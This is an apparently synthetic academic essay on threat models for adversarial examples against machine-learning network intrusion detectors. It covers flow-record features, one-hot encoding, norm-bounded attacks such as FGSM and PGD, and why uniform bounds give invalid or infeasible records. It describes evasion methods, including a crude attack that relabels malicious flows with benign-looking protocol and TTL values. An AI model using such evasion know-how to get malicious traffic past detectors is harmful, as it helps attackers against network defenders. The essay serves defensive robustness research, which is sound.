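# Realistic Threat Models for Adversarial Examples on Tabular Network Traffic Data

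## Flow records, intrusion detectors and the attack model taken from images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers first studied these inputs with images, where a faint change to the pixels can turn a correct label into a wrong one. They have since applied the same methods to intrusion detectors, models that use tables of traffic data to label each network connection as benign or malicious.

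Any test of such a detector needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Many studies took theirs from research on images, in which the attacker can change each input independently by up to the same small amount. Whether that makes sense for network traffic depends on what the inputs are and where they come from.

*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) divides detection systems into two families. Signature-based systems compare traffic with patterns from known attacks, so they raise few false alarms but miss uncatalogued attacks. Anomaly-based systems model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which can catch new attacks but produces more false alarms. Machine-learning detectors came later and were expected to generalise better with less expert upkeep.

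### From packets to a row in a table

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses, port numbers and protocol flags, and usually a payload. Raw packet recordings are bulky, so monitoring software condenses them into flow records, which are table rows that each summarise one network connection. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis on network intrusion detection systems, describes the usual procedure. The software groups packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol, typically within some time window, and computes statistics over each group, such as how long the exchange lasted.

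The documentation of Zeek, an open-source traffic monitor, includes a real flow record. It describes a name lookup over UDP, with service "dns", a duration of 0.067 seconds, 62 bytes sent, 141 bytes received and two packets in each direction. The same row has a second pair of byte counts, 118 and 197, which include the packet headers, so "bytes" can mean two things within one row. Duration is also ambiguous, because Zeek leaves out trailing TCP packets that carry no new data.

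The *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) is an internet standard for transmitting flow data, but researchers have not settled on one set of columns. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, surveyed 89 public datasets and found some with 10 to 15 features and others with more than 100.

The running example is a hypothetical record that summarises a malicious connection delivering an exploit to a vulnerable web server.

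| Column | Value | Kind of column |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | categorical |
| Service | http | categorical |
| Packets | 10 | integer |
| Bytes | 5,000 | integer |
| Duration | 2 seconds | continuous |
| Bytes per packet | 500 | derived (5,000 ÷ 10) |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | derived (5,000 ÷ 2) |

The monitor computes these values from the packets the attacker sends and the server's replies, so the attacker never enters them directly. Much of the research ignores this process. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) uses the standard terms "feature-space attack" for one that edits the numbers given to the model, and "problem-space attack" for one that changes the real object, here the traffic, from which software computes those numbers.

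A detector takes the row as a list of numbers, x, and computes a score. For example, the detector in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) is a neural network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. A cut-off on that output separates malicious flows from benign ones. Because attacks are rare, even small error rates cause problems. In an example from Goldschmidt and Chudá, there is one attack for every hundred benign flows, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. Its operators get 100 false alarms for every 99 real detections.

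### Column types and one-hot encoding

The columns in the example allow different kinds of changes. Duration is continuous, so 2.013 seconds is as valid as 2. Packet and byte counts are integers, so a connection cannot have 10.4 packets. Many datasets also have binary columns, such as whether a login succeeded, which must be 0 or 1. Protocol and service are categories with no order. The derived columns cannot change independently because they are completely determined by bytes, packets and duration.

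Some derived columns depend on traffic outside the connection. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) describes columns that summarise connections to the same host over the previous two seconds, and others that use a window of 100 connections.

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a protocol name such as TCP has to be converted. Writing TCP as 1, UDP as 2 and ICMP as 3 would place UDP halfway between the other two, and *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework* (2021) rejects integer codes because a model may learn that meaningless order. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. With columns in the order TCP, UDP, ICMP, the example record's protocol becomes (1, 0, 0).

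One-hot encoding makes the table much wider. NSL-KDD, the older of the two datasets that recur in this literature, has 41 features, 38 numeric and three categorical (protocol, service and connection-state flag). *AutoIDS* (2019) lists 3 protocols, 70 services and 11 flags, which become 84 one-hot columns. Adding the numeric features gives 122 columns, the total that *A concise method for feature selection via normalized frequencies* (2021) also reports.

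Other papers give feature counts that are off by one. *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System* starts from 42 features and reports 122 after encoding, but replacing 3 of the 42 columns with 84 would give 123. The network that Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) built for *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* has 123 inputs. The correct total is 122, which comes from starting with 41 features and replacing 3 of them with 84 columns.

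Of the model's 122 input columns, 84 therefore encode three facts about the connection, and in any genuine record 81 of those 84 are zero. An attack that treats all 122 columns alike puts most of its perturbation into those 84. The next section explains the odd geometric consequences.

### NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15

NSL-KDD derives from seven weeks of traffic simulated in 1998 for DARPA'98, a US military evaluation programme, and meant to resemble traffic at Air Force bases. That traffic became the KDD'99 table, used in a data-mining contest. Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of KDD'99's training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. They removed the duplicates, sampled the rest to favour records that standard classifiers got wrong, and published the result as NSL-KDD, with 125,973 training and 22,544 test records.

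They did not claim to have fixed every problem, and warned that the dataset may not represent real networks well. The dataset's page at the University of New Brunswick repeats this warning and now also says that the dataset is unavailable. Flood says more bluntly that almost all the attacks are outdated, with targets such as Windows NT, and that much of the background traffic uses obsolete protocols.

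UNSW-NB15 came out in 2015 as a more modern replacement. According to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), its Canberra laboratory used the commercial traffic generator IXIA PerfectStorm, captured 100 gigabytes of packets and derived 2,540,044 records with nine types of attack. The university counts 49 features including the class label, which *NBcoded* (2021) breaks down into 47 features and two label columns. A smaller partition has 175,341 training and 82,332 test records. For this dataset, *A concise method for feature selection via normalized frequencies* lists 42 features, of which 37 are numeric, 3 categorical and 2 binary.

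Sources disagree about whether the benign traffic in UNSW-NB15 is real or synthetic. The university calls it real, while FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry *UNSW-NB15* and Flood both list it as synthetic. The classes are also very uneven in size. *Ensemble Classifier Design Tuned to Dataset Characteristics for Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) counts 2,218,761 normal records and 174 worm records. *UNSW-NB15 Computer Security Dataset* (2021) found that the classes also overlap heavily.

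For work on evasion, a more important defect is that UNSW-NB15's labels can be predicted from features with no apparent connection to how the attacks work. Flood found that protocol and time-to-live (TTL) alone separate the dataset's benign and malicious records with 98% accuracy. TTL is a counter in each packet header that every router on the path reduces by one. Flood then built a deliberately crude attack that relabelled every malicious flow as UDP, adjusted its round-trip time and gave it benign-looking TTL values. It fooled every model in the comparison without access to their parameters. A high evasion rate on this dataset may therefore reflect the laboratory set-up more than the detectors or attackers.

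The DARPA traffic had a similar fault. Tavallaee and colleagues recount that TTL values of 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic. KDD'99's 41 features happen to leave out TTL, so NSL-KDD doesn't have this fault, but UNSW-NB15 includes TTL again.

Both datasets are still in use. Grini and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on NSL-KDD, and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses a version of UNSW-NB15. This is reasonable because, as Goldschmidt and Chudá acknowledge, a fair comparison between detectors needs a fixed dataset, even though that dataset will become outdated.

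### Measuring a change, and finding a harmful one

Before training, researchers commonly rescale each numeric column so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Suppose, for illustration, that durations in the data run from 0 to 100 seconds and byte counts from 0 to 100,000. The example record then has a duration of 0.02 and a byte count of 0.05. Now let an attacker add 0.03 to the duration and subtract 0.04 from the byte count. Four common norms measure the size of that change in different ways:

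- L0 is the number of columns that change: 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.04.

The L-infinity ball of radius ε around a record contains every input in which no feature differs from the original by more than ε. With ε = 0.04, the ball contains the change above. It would also contain the record if every other column had moved by 0.04 too, because L-infinity limits how far each column moves, not how many columns move. A limit like this, which treats every feature alike, is called a uniform norm bound.

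The same change looks larger in the original units. The connection now lasts 5 seconds instead of 2, and its byte count has dropped from 5,000 to 1,000, so an ε of 0.04 is enough here to remove four fifths of the record's bytes.

To find a harmful point inside the ball, most attacks use the model's own gradient. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for x moves away from the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each column, how steeply the loss rises as that column increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, takes one step:

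x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves every column with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss rises with duration and falls with bytes, FGSM at ε = 0.04 moves the example record to 6 seconds and 1,000 bytes and shifts the 84 one-hot columns in the same step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

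Here Π returns the point to the allowed set. For an L-infinity ball, it clips each column to within ε of its starting value, and usually also to the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.04, a column whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so a column's value can also reverse direction, which usually makes PGD the stronger attack.

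The formulas for FGSM and PGD don't account for what each column means. Grini and colleagues compared seven attack methods and judged the two among the less suitable for intrusion detectors because they tend to modify every traffic attribute at once.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas use the gradient, so they require access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the internals and has two main options: query the detector and learn from its outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that with FGSM or PGD. The second option works only if the resulting examples also fool the real detector, a property called transferability.

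elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that queries are practical, since an outsider does not normally get to see what an intrusion detector outputs. Opinions on transfer differ. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, write that it often fails on network traffic, where feature distributions vary. Sheatsley and colleagues measured transfer rates of up to 93% for one of their attacks and 100% for another. But the neural networks in their test each learned from one fifth of the same training set, which is about as favourable as transfer gets. A real attacker would have to guess what the victim's traffic looks like.

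White-box tests remain in use because they show defenders the worst case, which is useful to know and which Sheatsley and colleagues compare to an insider threat. But what an attacker knows about the model is separate from what the attacker can change. Even an insider with the full parameters has to send packets, and an attack with no knowledge of the model can still output a record that no network could produce.

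### Why the bound suited images, and what a feasible attack needs

In image classification, a small L-infinity bound has a clear justification. All pixels share one scale, commonly 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 levels means the same thing for every pixel. A small change to each pixel is also hard to see. According to Ennaji and colleagues, the norm ball is meant to keep the altered picture looking unchanged to a person, so that its true label stays the same.

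With this bound, an attack model for images needs no separate rules about which inputs are valid, which values the attacker can change, or whether the label still holds. Any grid of values between 0 and 255 is an image, someone who edits an image file can set every pixel, and a picture of a cat with slightly different pixels is still a picture of a cat.

None of this holds automatically for flow records. Sheatsley and colleagues and Grini and colleagues both point out that invisibility to the human eye is irrelevant here, because nobody looks at the row. An attack on a detector is feasible only if the altered record is valid, the attacker can produce it, and the traffic still does its harm. A change can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

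A valid record respects encodings, ranges and domain constraints, which are rules that every genuine record obeys. The change from the norms example produces an invalid record if the attack edits only duration and bytes. A connection that transfers 1,000 bytes in 10 packets over 5 seconds has 100 bytes per packet and 200 bytes per second, but the derived columns still hold 500 and 2,500, which no monitor would compute for that connection.

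Invalid rows are common in attack research. Grini and colleagues passed the output of their seven attacks through a filter and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid. That figure is the worst case among the attacks. On the other hand, the filter they list checks binary values, protocols, services and flags, and makes no comparison between byte counts and packet counts, so a stricter one might well reject more. (Real data can fail too: Tavallaee and colleagues found two records in the KDD'99 test set with ICMP, a protocol, entered as the service, and deleted them.)

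A record may be valid yet impossible for the attacker to produce. Sheatsley and colleagues cite round-trip time as a feature that attackers do not control. Suppose that the example record also had a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds and that an attack lowered it to 5. Clients close to the server routinely produce such values, so the record is valid. The attacker can add delay but cannot shorten the path to the server without launching the attack from another machine. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* acknowledges that its method forces altered flows to satisfy domain constraints but does not guarantee that a real attacker could produce them.

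The altered flow must also still do harm. If the attacker replaces the example connection with a UDP name lookup and keeps every column consistent, the record is valid, and anyone can send such packets. But the vulnerable web server listens for TCP connections, so the exploit never reaches it, and the detector's benign label is correct. This problem arises in the literature because the constraint rules of Sheatsley and colleagues let an attack switch a flow between TCP and UDP as long as the dependent columns change to match, and Flood's crude attack did so.

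The attack in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* has a related problem. It moves each malicious flow along a line towards a benign average, and at full strength all 15,000 flows land on the same point. The paper rightly counts that result as a single model decision repeated 15,000 times. The flows' values no longer distinguish one attack from another, and it is hard to see how they are still attacks.

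Harm is the hardest of the three to check from a table, since a flow record does not show whether an exploit worked. Even the attacks in the unaltered data may not have caused harm. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues, who found that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets did not achieve their malicious purpose or assumed unrealistic server configurations.

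## What an L-infinity ball contains when some columns are categories

An L-infinity ball around a duration or a byte count at least contains values that a real connection might have. A one-hot column takes only two values, 0 and 1, and a small change to either gives a number that no encoder would produce.

### The distance between two categories

A category switch sets one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. With columns in the order TCP, UDP, ICMP, a change from TCP to UDP takes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The difference is (−1, +1, 0), which gives these distances:

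- L-infinity: the largest single change is 1.
- L2: √(1² + 1²) = √2, about 1.41.
- L1: 1 + 1 = 2.

The distances are the same for any two categories, however many categories the feature has. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, use the same fact in AURORA, their tool for testing tabular classifiers, which counts a valid switch between categories as exactly two changed positions.

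When ε is below 1, the original is the only valid one-hot vector in the ball, because every other one differs from it by 1 in two columns. At ε = 1 the ball contains all of them, because the others all lie at exactly that distance. NSL-KDD's protocols, services and flags give 3 × 70 × 11 = 2,310 combinations. The ball contains only one of these just below ε = 1 but all 2,310 at ε = 1, including combinations that no network produces.

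Any ε that lets a record switch from TCP to UDP also lets it switch to ICMP. If the numeric columns also run from 0 to 1, a ball with ε = 1 contains every possible input, so a single ε either forbids all category switches or places no limit on any column.

The L-infinity distance also doesn't depend on how many categories change. Switching protocol, service and flag together, instead of just one of them, leaves it at 1 but raises the L1 distance from 2 to 6 and the L2 distance from 1.41 to 2.45. However, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that a switch always adds the same large L2 distance, while a numeric change that fools the model equally well may add far less. No single budget can therefore both allow a switch and tightly limit the numeric columns.

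### Fractions of a category

What the ball does contain, for ε below 1, is fractions. With ε = 0.1 and an original protocol of TCP, it includes:

| TCP | UDP | ICMP | Meaning, if it had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 TCP, 0.1 UDP |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all of TCP plus a tenth of each alternative |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | nine tenths of a protocol |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | more than all of TCP (only without clipping to 0–1) |

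Silva and colleagues treat a one-hot group as invalid if it contains values other than 0 and 1, has several active columns, or has no active columns. Every row of the table breaks at least one of these rules.

Without a fixed ε, an attack can produce values much further from valid ones. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, on 1,000 flow records from the intrusion dataset GeNIS. The connection-state columns, which should hold 0 or 1, reached values as high as 247,739. The 1,000 records had more than 8,000 active state values in total, where valid data would have exactly 1,000. A small ε would have ruled out the huge values but still allowed fractional ones.

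One repair is to decode the result by setting the largest value in each group to 1 and the rest to 0, as AURORA's constrained attacks do. This restores the original category whenever ε < 0.5. Inside the ball, the original category's column is at least 1 − ε and every other column is at most ε, so another category can overtake it only if ε > 0.5. At exactly 0.5 there can be a tie. With ε = 0.3, decoding always restores the original protocol, service and flag, which erases everything the attack did to NSL-KDD's 84 one-hot columns.

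Decoding keeps the numeric changes, but they were computed to work together with the fractions, so the decoded record may no longer fool the detector. Silva and colleagues saw a related effect with another attack, Boundary Attack. Some examples aimed at one class ended up in another because the rules were applied only after the attack had finished.

When the ball's radius is between 0.5 and 1, decoding can change the category even though the ball contains no other valid category. The decoded record is then at distance 1 from the original, outside the ball that was supposed to limit the attack.

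Decision trees do something similar to decoding. A tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, and because a one-hot column takes only the values 0 and 1 in training, software commonly sets that threshold at 0.5. Moving a column from 0 to 0.3 leaves it on the same side, so the prediction doesn't change. For ε below 0.5, the one-hot part of the ball has no effect on such a tree, whereas a neural network responds to every fraction. If a study compares the two on NSL-KDD with ε = 0.1, the attacker has 122 useful columns against the network and at most 38 against the tree, and some of the tree's apparent robustness would come from that difference.

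### How far fractions can move a score

Fractional values in the category columns would matter little if their combined effect on the detector stayed close to that of a real switch. This is easy to check for a linear detector, since its score is a weighted sum of the columns. Suppose a higher score means "more benign", and half of the 70 service columns have a weight of +0.2 while the other half have a weight of −0.2. The record's actual service has a negative weight, and ε = 0.1.

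If columns may leave the 0–1 range, the attacker raises every column with a positive weight and lowers every column with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the score, so the score rises by 70 × 0.02 = 1.4.

Clipping to 0–1 removes some of these moves, because the other 34 negative columns are already at 0 and can't go lower. The 35 positive columns can still rise from 0 to 0.1, which adds 0.70, and the active column can fall from 1 to 0.9, which adds 0.02, for a total of 0.72.

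At best, a real switch replaces a weight of −0.2 with one of +0.2, which moves the score by 0.4. Even the clipped ball gives the attacker 1.8 times that effect, using a record that has 36 services at once. The ball overstates the effect of a switch for any ε above about 0.056, where 7.2ε equals 0.4.

Nearly all of the excess comes from breaking the rule that the columns add up to 1. If the sum had to stay at 1, the attack could move at most 0.1 from the active service to services with positive weights. The score would rise by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a tenth of the effect of a full switch.

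With few columns and large weights, the ball instead understates the effect of changing a category. Suppose TCP has a weight of −2, UDP +2 and ICMP 0, again with ε = 0.1. Within the ball, the TCP column can fall by 0.1 and the UDP column can rise by 0.1, which moves the score by 0.4. An actual switch from TCP to UDP moves it by 4, ten times as much. A detector could pass every test at ε = 0.1 and still change its classification when the protocol changes.

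The ball's effect is the sum of small contributions from all the columns, so it grows with the number of categories, while a switch involves only two weights. For small ε, the same arithmetic holds approximately for a neural network, with the gradient in place of the weights. A result from the ball therefore can't safely be used as an upper or lower bound on the effect of category switches.

### How scaling changes the meaning of ε

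The discussion above assumes that one-hot columns keep their values of 0 and 1. Some pipelines instead standardise (z-score) every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a one-hot column is 1 in a fraction p of the records, its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Switching it on or off then changes the scaled value by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of records in the category | Cost of switching the column |
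|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32 |

Switching a category changes a z-scored column least when the category's frequency p is 0.5, and that change is 2, so a z-scored ball with ε below 2 still contains no category switch. At larger ε, whether the ball contains a switch depends on how common both categories are, because a switch changes two columns and its L-infinity distance is the larger of the two changes. With ε = 4, a record could move from a category with p = 0.5 to one with p = 0.1, but not to one with p = 0.001.

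The ball now separates categories, but only by how common they were in the training data, and a rare service may be as easy for an attacker to use as a common one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that the main constraint should be the attacker's cost rather than similarity, which leads to a separate budget for each feature. Setting ε = 4 would also let every numeric column move by up to four standard deviations.

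Numeric columns have their own scaling problem. Min-max scaling divides by a column's full range, and a single extreme record can set that range. According to *NSL KDD*, a copy of the dataset on the Hugging Face platform, the largest number of bytes sent in one connection is 1.38 billion. With the smallest value at 0, an ε of 0.01 allows the following changes:

| NSL-KDD column | Largest value | Change allowed at ε = 0.01 |
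|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 1.38 billion | 13.8 million bytes |
| Duration | 42,900 seconds | 429 seconds |
| Recent connections to the same host | 511 | 5 connections |
| Failed logins | 5 | 0.05 of a login |
| Protocol is TCP | 1 | 0.01 of a protocol |

On this scale, the running example's 5,000 bytes could become anything from 0 to 13.8 million, and its two-second duration could become seven minutes. But the same ε is too small to add one failed login. An integer column with range R can change by 1 only if ε is at least 1/R, so columns that count rare events behave much like categories.

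The completed web connections in the Hugging Face preview of the dataset send between 199 and 353 bytes. The change that ε = 0.01 allows is about 90,000 times the gap between those two values, so an attack within this seemingly small limit can move a web request far outside the range of web requests the detector was trained on. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) notes that when a column has outliers, scaling shrinks the differences between ordinary values and can disturb some algorithms.

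The survey also describes a common remedy, taking logarithms of columns with wide ranges. Suppose the pipeline replaces each byte count b with ln(1 + b) and then applies min-max scaling. The transformed maximum is about 21, so ε = 0.01 permits a shift of up to 0.21, which multiplies or divides the count by at most about 1.23. The 5,000-byte count can now range from roughly 4,050 to 6,170. The logarithm reduces the largest allowed change to this count from 13.8 million bytes to about 1,170, although a paper would report ε = 0.01 in both cases.

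Measuring categories and numbers separately still requires choosing how to weight them against each other. AURORA adds the number of changed category positions to a scaled distance for the numeric columns, and penalises examples whose total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2 for each categorical feature plus the medians of the numeric ones. In the GeNIS test, which used two categorical and two numeric features, the threshold was between 4.02 and 4.07 for every attack that produced adversarial examples. The categorical features contributed 4 of that, so the numeric medians barely affected the threshold.

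### Integer codes and false neighbours

Some pipelines encode categories as integers, even though this creates a false order. *Intrusion Detection using Spatial-Temporal features based on Riemannian Manifold* (2021) describes this for NSL-KDD, where TCP, UDP and ICMP become 0, 0.5 and 1 after scaling.

TCP is now 0.5 from UDP and 1 from ICMP. A ball with ε = 0.5 around a TCP record includes UDP but excludes ICMP, while the same ball around a UDP record includes both TCP and ICMP. Listing ICMP second would swap the results for UDP and ICMP. *Identifying Relevant Features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 Dataset* (2023) states that the order of its codes is arbitrary and reflects no notion of distance between categories. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) avoids integer codes because their unintended order would distort the distances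 it measures.

The effect is stronger with more categories. Seventy services coded as consecutive integers are 1/69 apart after scaling, or about 0.014. With ε = 0.1, a service in the middle of the list can move to any of the six nearest codes on either side. If the codes were alphabetical, "finger", which looks up users, would be close to "ftp", which transfers files. Rounding to the nearest code can replace a service once ε exceeds about 0.007, while one-hot columns need an ε above 0.5. An attack with ε = 0.1 can therefore change the service when it is coded as an integer but not when it is one-hot encoded.

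It's easy to miss that port numbers are categories because they are written as integers. *MCAD CIC 3xN*, a flow dataset on Hugging Face, stores the destination port this way. If the column covers all ports from 0 to 65,535, then ε = 0.01 lets the port change by up to 655. The ball around port 80, used for web traffic, therefore includes port 22, used for remote logins, but not port 8080, a common alternative port for web servers.

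A learned embedding, which represents each category as a list of numbers fitted to the data, avoids an arbitrary order. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) proposes one because attacks on mixed columns may otherwise produce inconsistent or illegal examples. The distances then reflect patterns in the data, but they don't indicate whether an attacker could replace one service with another and keep the exploit working. Someone has to specify the possible switches directly, as *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) does with a matrix that assigns each switch a cost.

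### Derived columns that no longer agree

Derived columns can disagree with their inputs even when an attack changes all of them. Suppose an attack on the running example raises the 5,000 bytes by 10% and lowers both the 10 packets and the mean of 500 bytes per packet by 10%. The record now contains 5,500 bytes, 9 packets and a mean of 450.

Each value is plausible alone, but a flow with 5,500 bytes and 9 packets has a mean packet size of about 611 bytes, not 450. The attack lowered the mean even though its changes to the byte and packet counts should have raised it.

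FGSM and PGD set each column's direction separately, so they would preserve the relationship between bytes, packets and mean only by coincidence. The permitted values of these three columns form a solid box, but the consistent values form a curved surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so almost every point in the box is inconsistent.

Recomputing the mean afterwards makes the record consistent, but the detector then receives 611 instead of the attack's 450, which may undo the evasion. If the budget allowed the mean to move by only 50, the corrected record is also outside the ball, even though its bytes and packets are within their limits. The ball therefore excludes some consistent records whose independent columns changed very little, as well as including inconsistent ones.

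Flow data often has numeric columns that depend on one another. *MCAD CIC 3xN* has columns for average packet size and bytes per second, and UNSW-NB15 has columns for bytes, packets and mean packet size. Categorical columns can also depend on one another. In the NSL-KDD preview, every record with the name-lookup service "domain_u" uses UDP and every "eco_i" record uses ICMP, so a believable change from http to "domain_u" must also change the protocol to UDP.

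He and colleagues found a clear example of this problem in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small L2 change that crosses the model's decision boundary, changed one person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In another record, both columns changed consistently. The researchers attributed this to coincidence, since nothing in DeepFool links the two columns.

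### Which attacks alter categorical columns in practice

The derivation predicts that FGSM and PGD with ε below 0.5 will never change a decoded category. He and colleagues' 2024 experiments offer a check, though not on network data. They ran both attacks with ε = 0.3 against logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. The five datasets were Adult (income), German (credit) and COMPAS, which mix numbers and categories, and two medical datasets.

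The researchers looked for changes in categorical features that ought to stay fixed, such as race and sex. FGSM and PGD changed none of them. DeepFool has no fixed ε. Against the neural network on Adult, it altered marital status in 1,096 of 6,513 examples (16.83%). In that test, the largest change to any column in a record averaged 0.42, so some changes unsurprisingly passed the halfway point.

He et al. conclude that FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes, cannot alter these one-hot features. This is true of FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.3, but because of the budget; both could alter them at ε = 0.6. Carlini–Wagner has no fixed limit, so its zero count describes only those runs.

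A larger benchmark, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), appears to find the opposite. It ran five attacks on 11 datasets, none of them network traffic. Three of the datasets (Adult, COMPAS and Electricity) contain categories. The benchmark one-hot encoded the categories, scaled the numbers to 0–1 and attacked logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers designed for tables. It then measured the share of columns that each attack altered.

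Against the three neural models, PGD altered about 50% of the categorical columns, while FGSM, its iterated version (the basic iterative method, or BIM), Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool altered between 0 and 1%. Against logistic regression, however, FGSM, BIM and PGD each altered 40 to 52%.

The formulas given by He and colleagues suggest that PGD alters one-hot columns because it starts from a random point in the ball, while BIM starts from the original record. If the gradient for a column is zero, BIM never moves it, and PGD leaves the initial noise in place. For a column at 0, the noise is negative about half the time, and clipping removes it; positive noise remains. The reverse happens for a column at 1. PGD should therefore alter about half the columns, which matches the benchmark result. This explanation is simpler than the one He and colleagues suggest, which is that PGD's projection step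 helps it navigate the discrete space of one-hot columns. BIM also clips its result to the permitted range, so projection hardly separates the two.

The reported distances support this reading. The paper gives ε = 0.3 as the standard setting for this part of the analysis, but PGD's average L2 distance against the plain neural network on Adult is 4.42. With 105 columns, no point in a ball of radius 0.3 can be further away than 0.3 × √105, about 3.07. An appendix lists ε = 1 as the best budget for that combination. At ε = 1, uniform starting noise in the 99 one-hot columns would by itself produce a distance of about 4.06, and changes to the six numeric columns could easily supply the rest. The figures for two other combinations fit in the same way:

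| Dataset and model | ε listed as best | L2 distance from noise alone | Reported L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, plain neural network | 1 | 4.06 | 4.42 |
| Adult, FTTransformer | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| COMPAS, FTTransformer | 1 | 2.89 | 3.14 |

PGD's 50% is probably leftover noise and is weak evidence that PGD can change categories. The count also includes raw columns, where a shift from 0 to 0.02 registers as a change. The 2024 study reported categories by name, so the two sets of results can differ this much without contradicting each other.

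The same explanation works for logistic regression. Its gradient depends on its weights, which are rarely exactly zero, so FGSM applies a step to every column. Clipping cancels the steps that would take a column below 0 or above 1, and roughly half remain. The near-zero figures for the neural models are harder to explain, particularly for the plain network, which would normally pass some gradient to every input. They suggest that something in the set-up blocked the gradient to the categorical columns.

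An intrusion detector that reads NSL-KDD's 84 one-hot columns directly will usually have a nonzero gradient for each of them, so FGSM will change many of them to fractions. It is therefore risky to assume that FGSM will leave protocol and service unchanged.

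## The case for keeping a uniform norm bound

Many recent studies of intrusion detectors still use a single ε for every column, although the researchers generally know that it allows impossible records. They keep it because the alternatives require decisions about networks and attackers, and those decisions can be wrong too.

### Reasons for a single ε

A norm bound takes one line to state, and another group can repeat the test without needing rules for valid traffic or a packet generator. Rules that are too loose accept impossible records, as the filter used by Grini and colleagues may have done, while overly strict rules reject traffic an attacker could send, so the test misses a real weakness.

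A shared limit also makes results easier to compare. But *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for image classifiers, warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, which would probably need a domain-specific threat model.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough general defence (ℓp is the family of norms that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity). It treats robustness inside a small ball as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A model F is ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. If a change too small to be meaningful alters the output, the model relies on something it should ignore, whether or not an attacker made the change.

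This argument works well for duration. A detector that changes its classification when the running example lasts 2.013 seconds instead of 2 is unreliable, because ordinary network delay varies by more than that. The argument works less well for one-hot columns. No connection has a value of 0.9 in its TCP column, so a detector can misclassify that input and still be right about every record it receives.

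Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing, whereas a distance is easy to compute and to prove things about. Flow records differ from images because many of their rules are exact arithmetic. For example, bytes per packet must equal bytes divided by packets. It is harder to formalise whether the altered traffic still does harm, and a norm bound doesn't determine that either.

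Finally, defenders rarely know an attacker's tools, so out of caution they may prefer a test that allows the attacker too much over one that allows too little.

### Sensitivity and exposure to attackers

A successful attack inside the norm ball can support the claim that small changes to a model's inputs alter its output, or the security claim that an attacker can get malicious traffic past the model. Only the security claim requires the altered record to be feasible.

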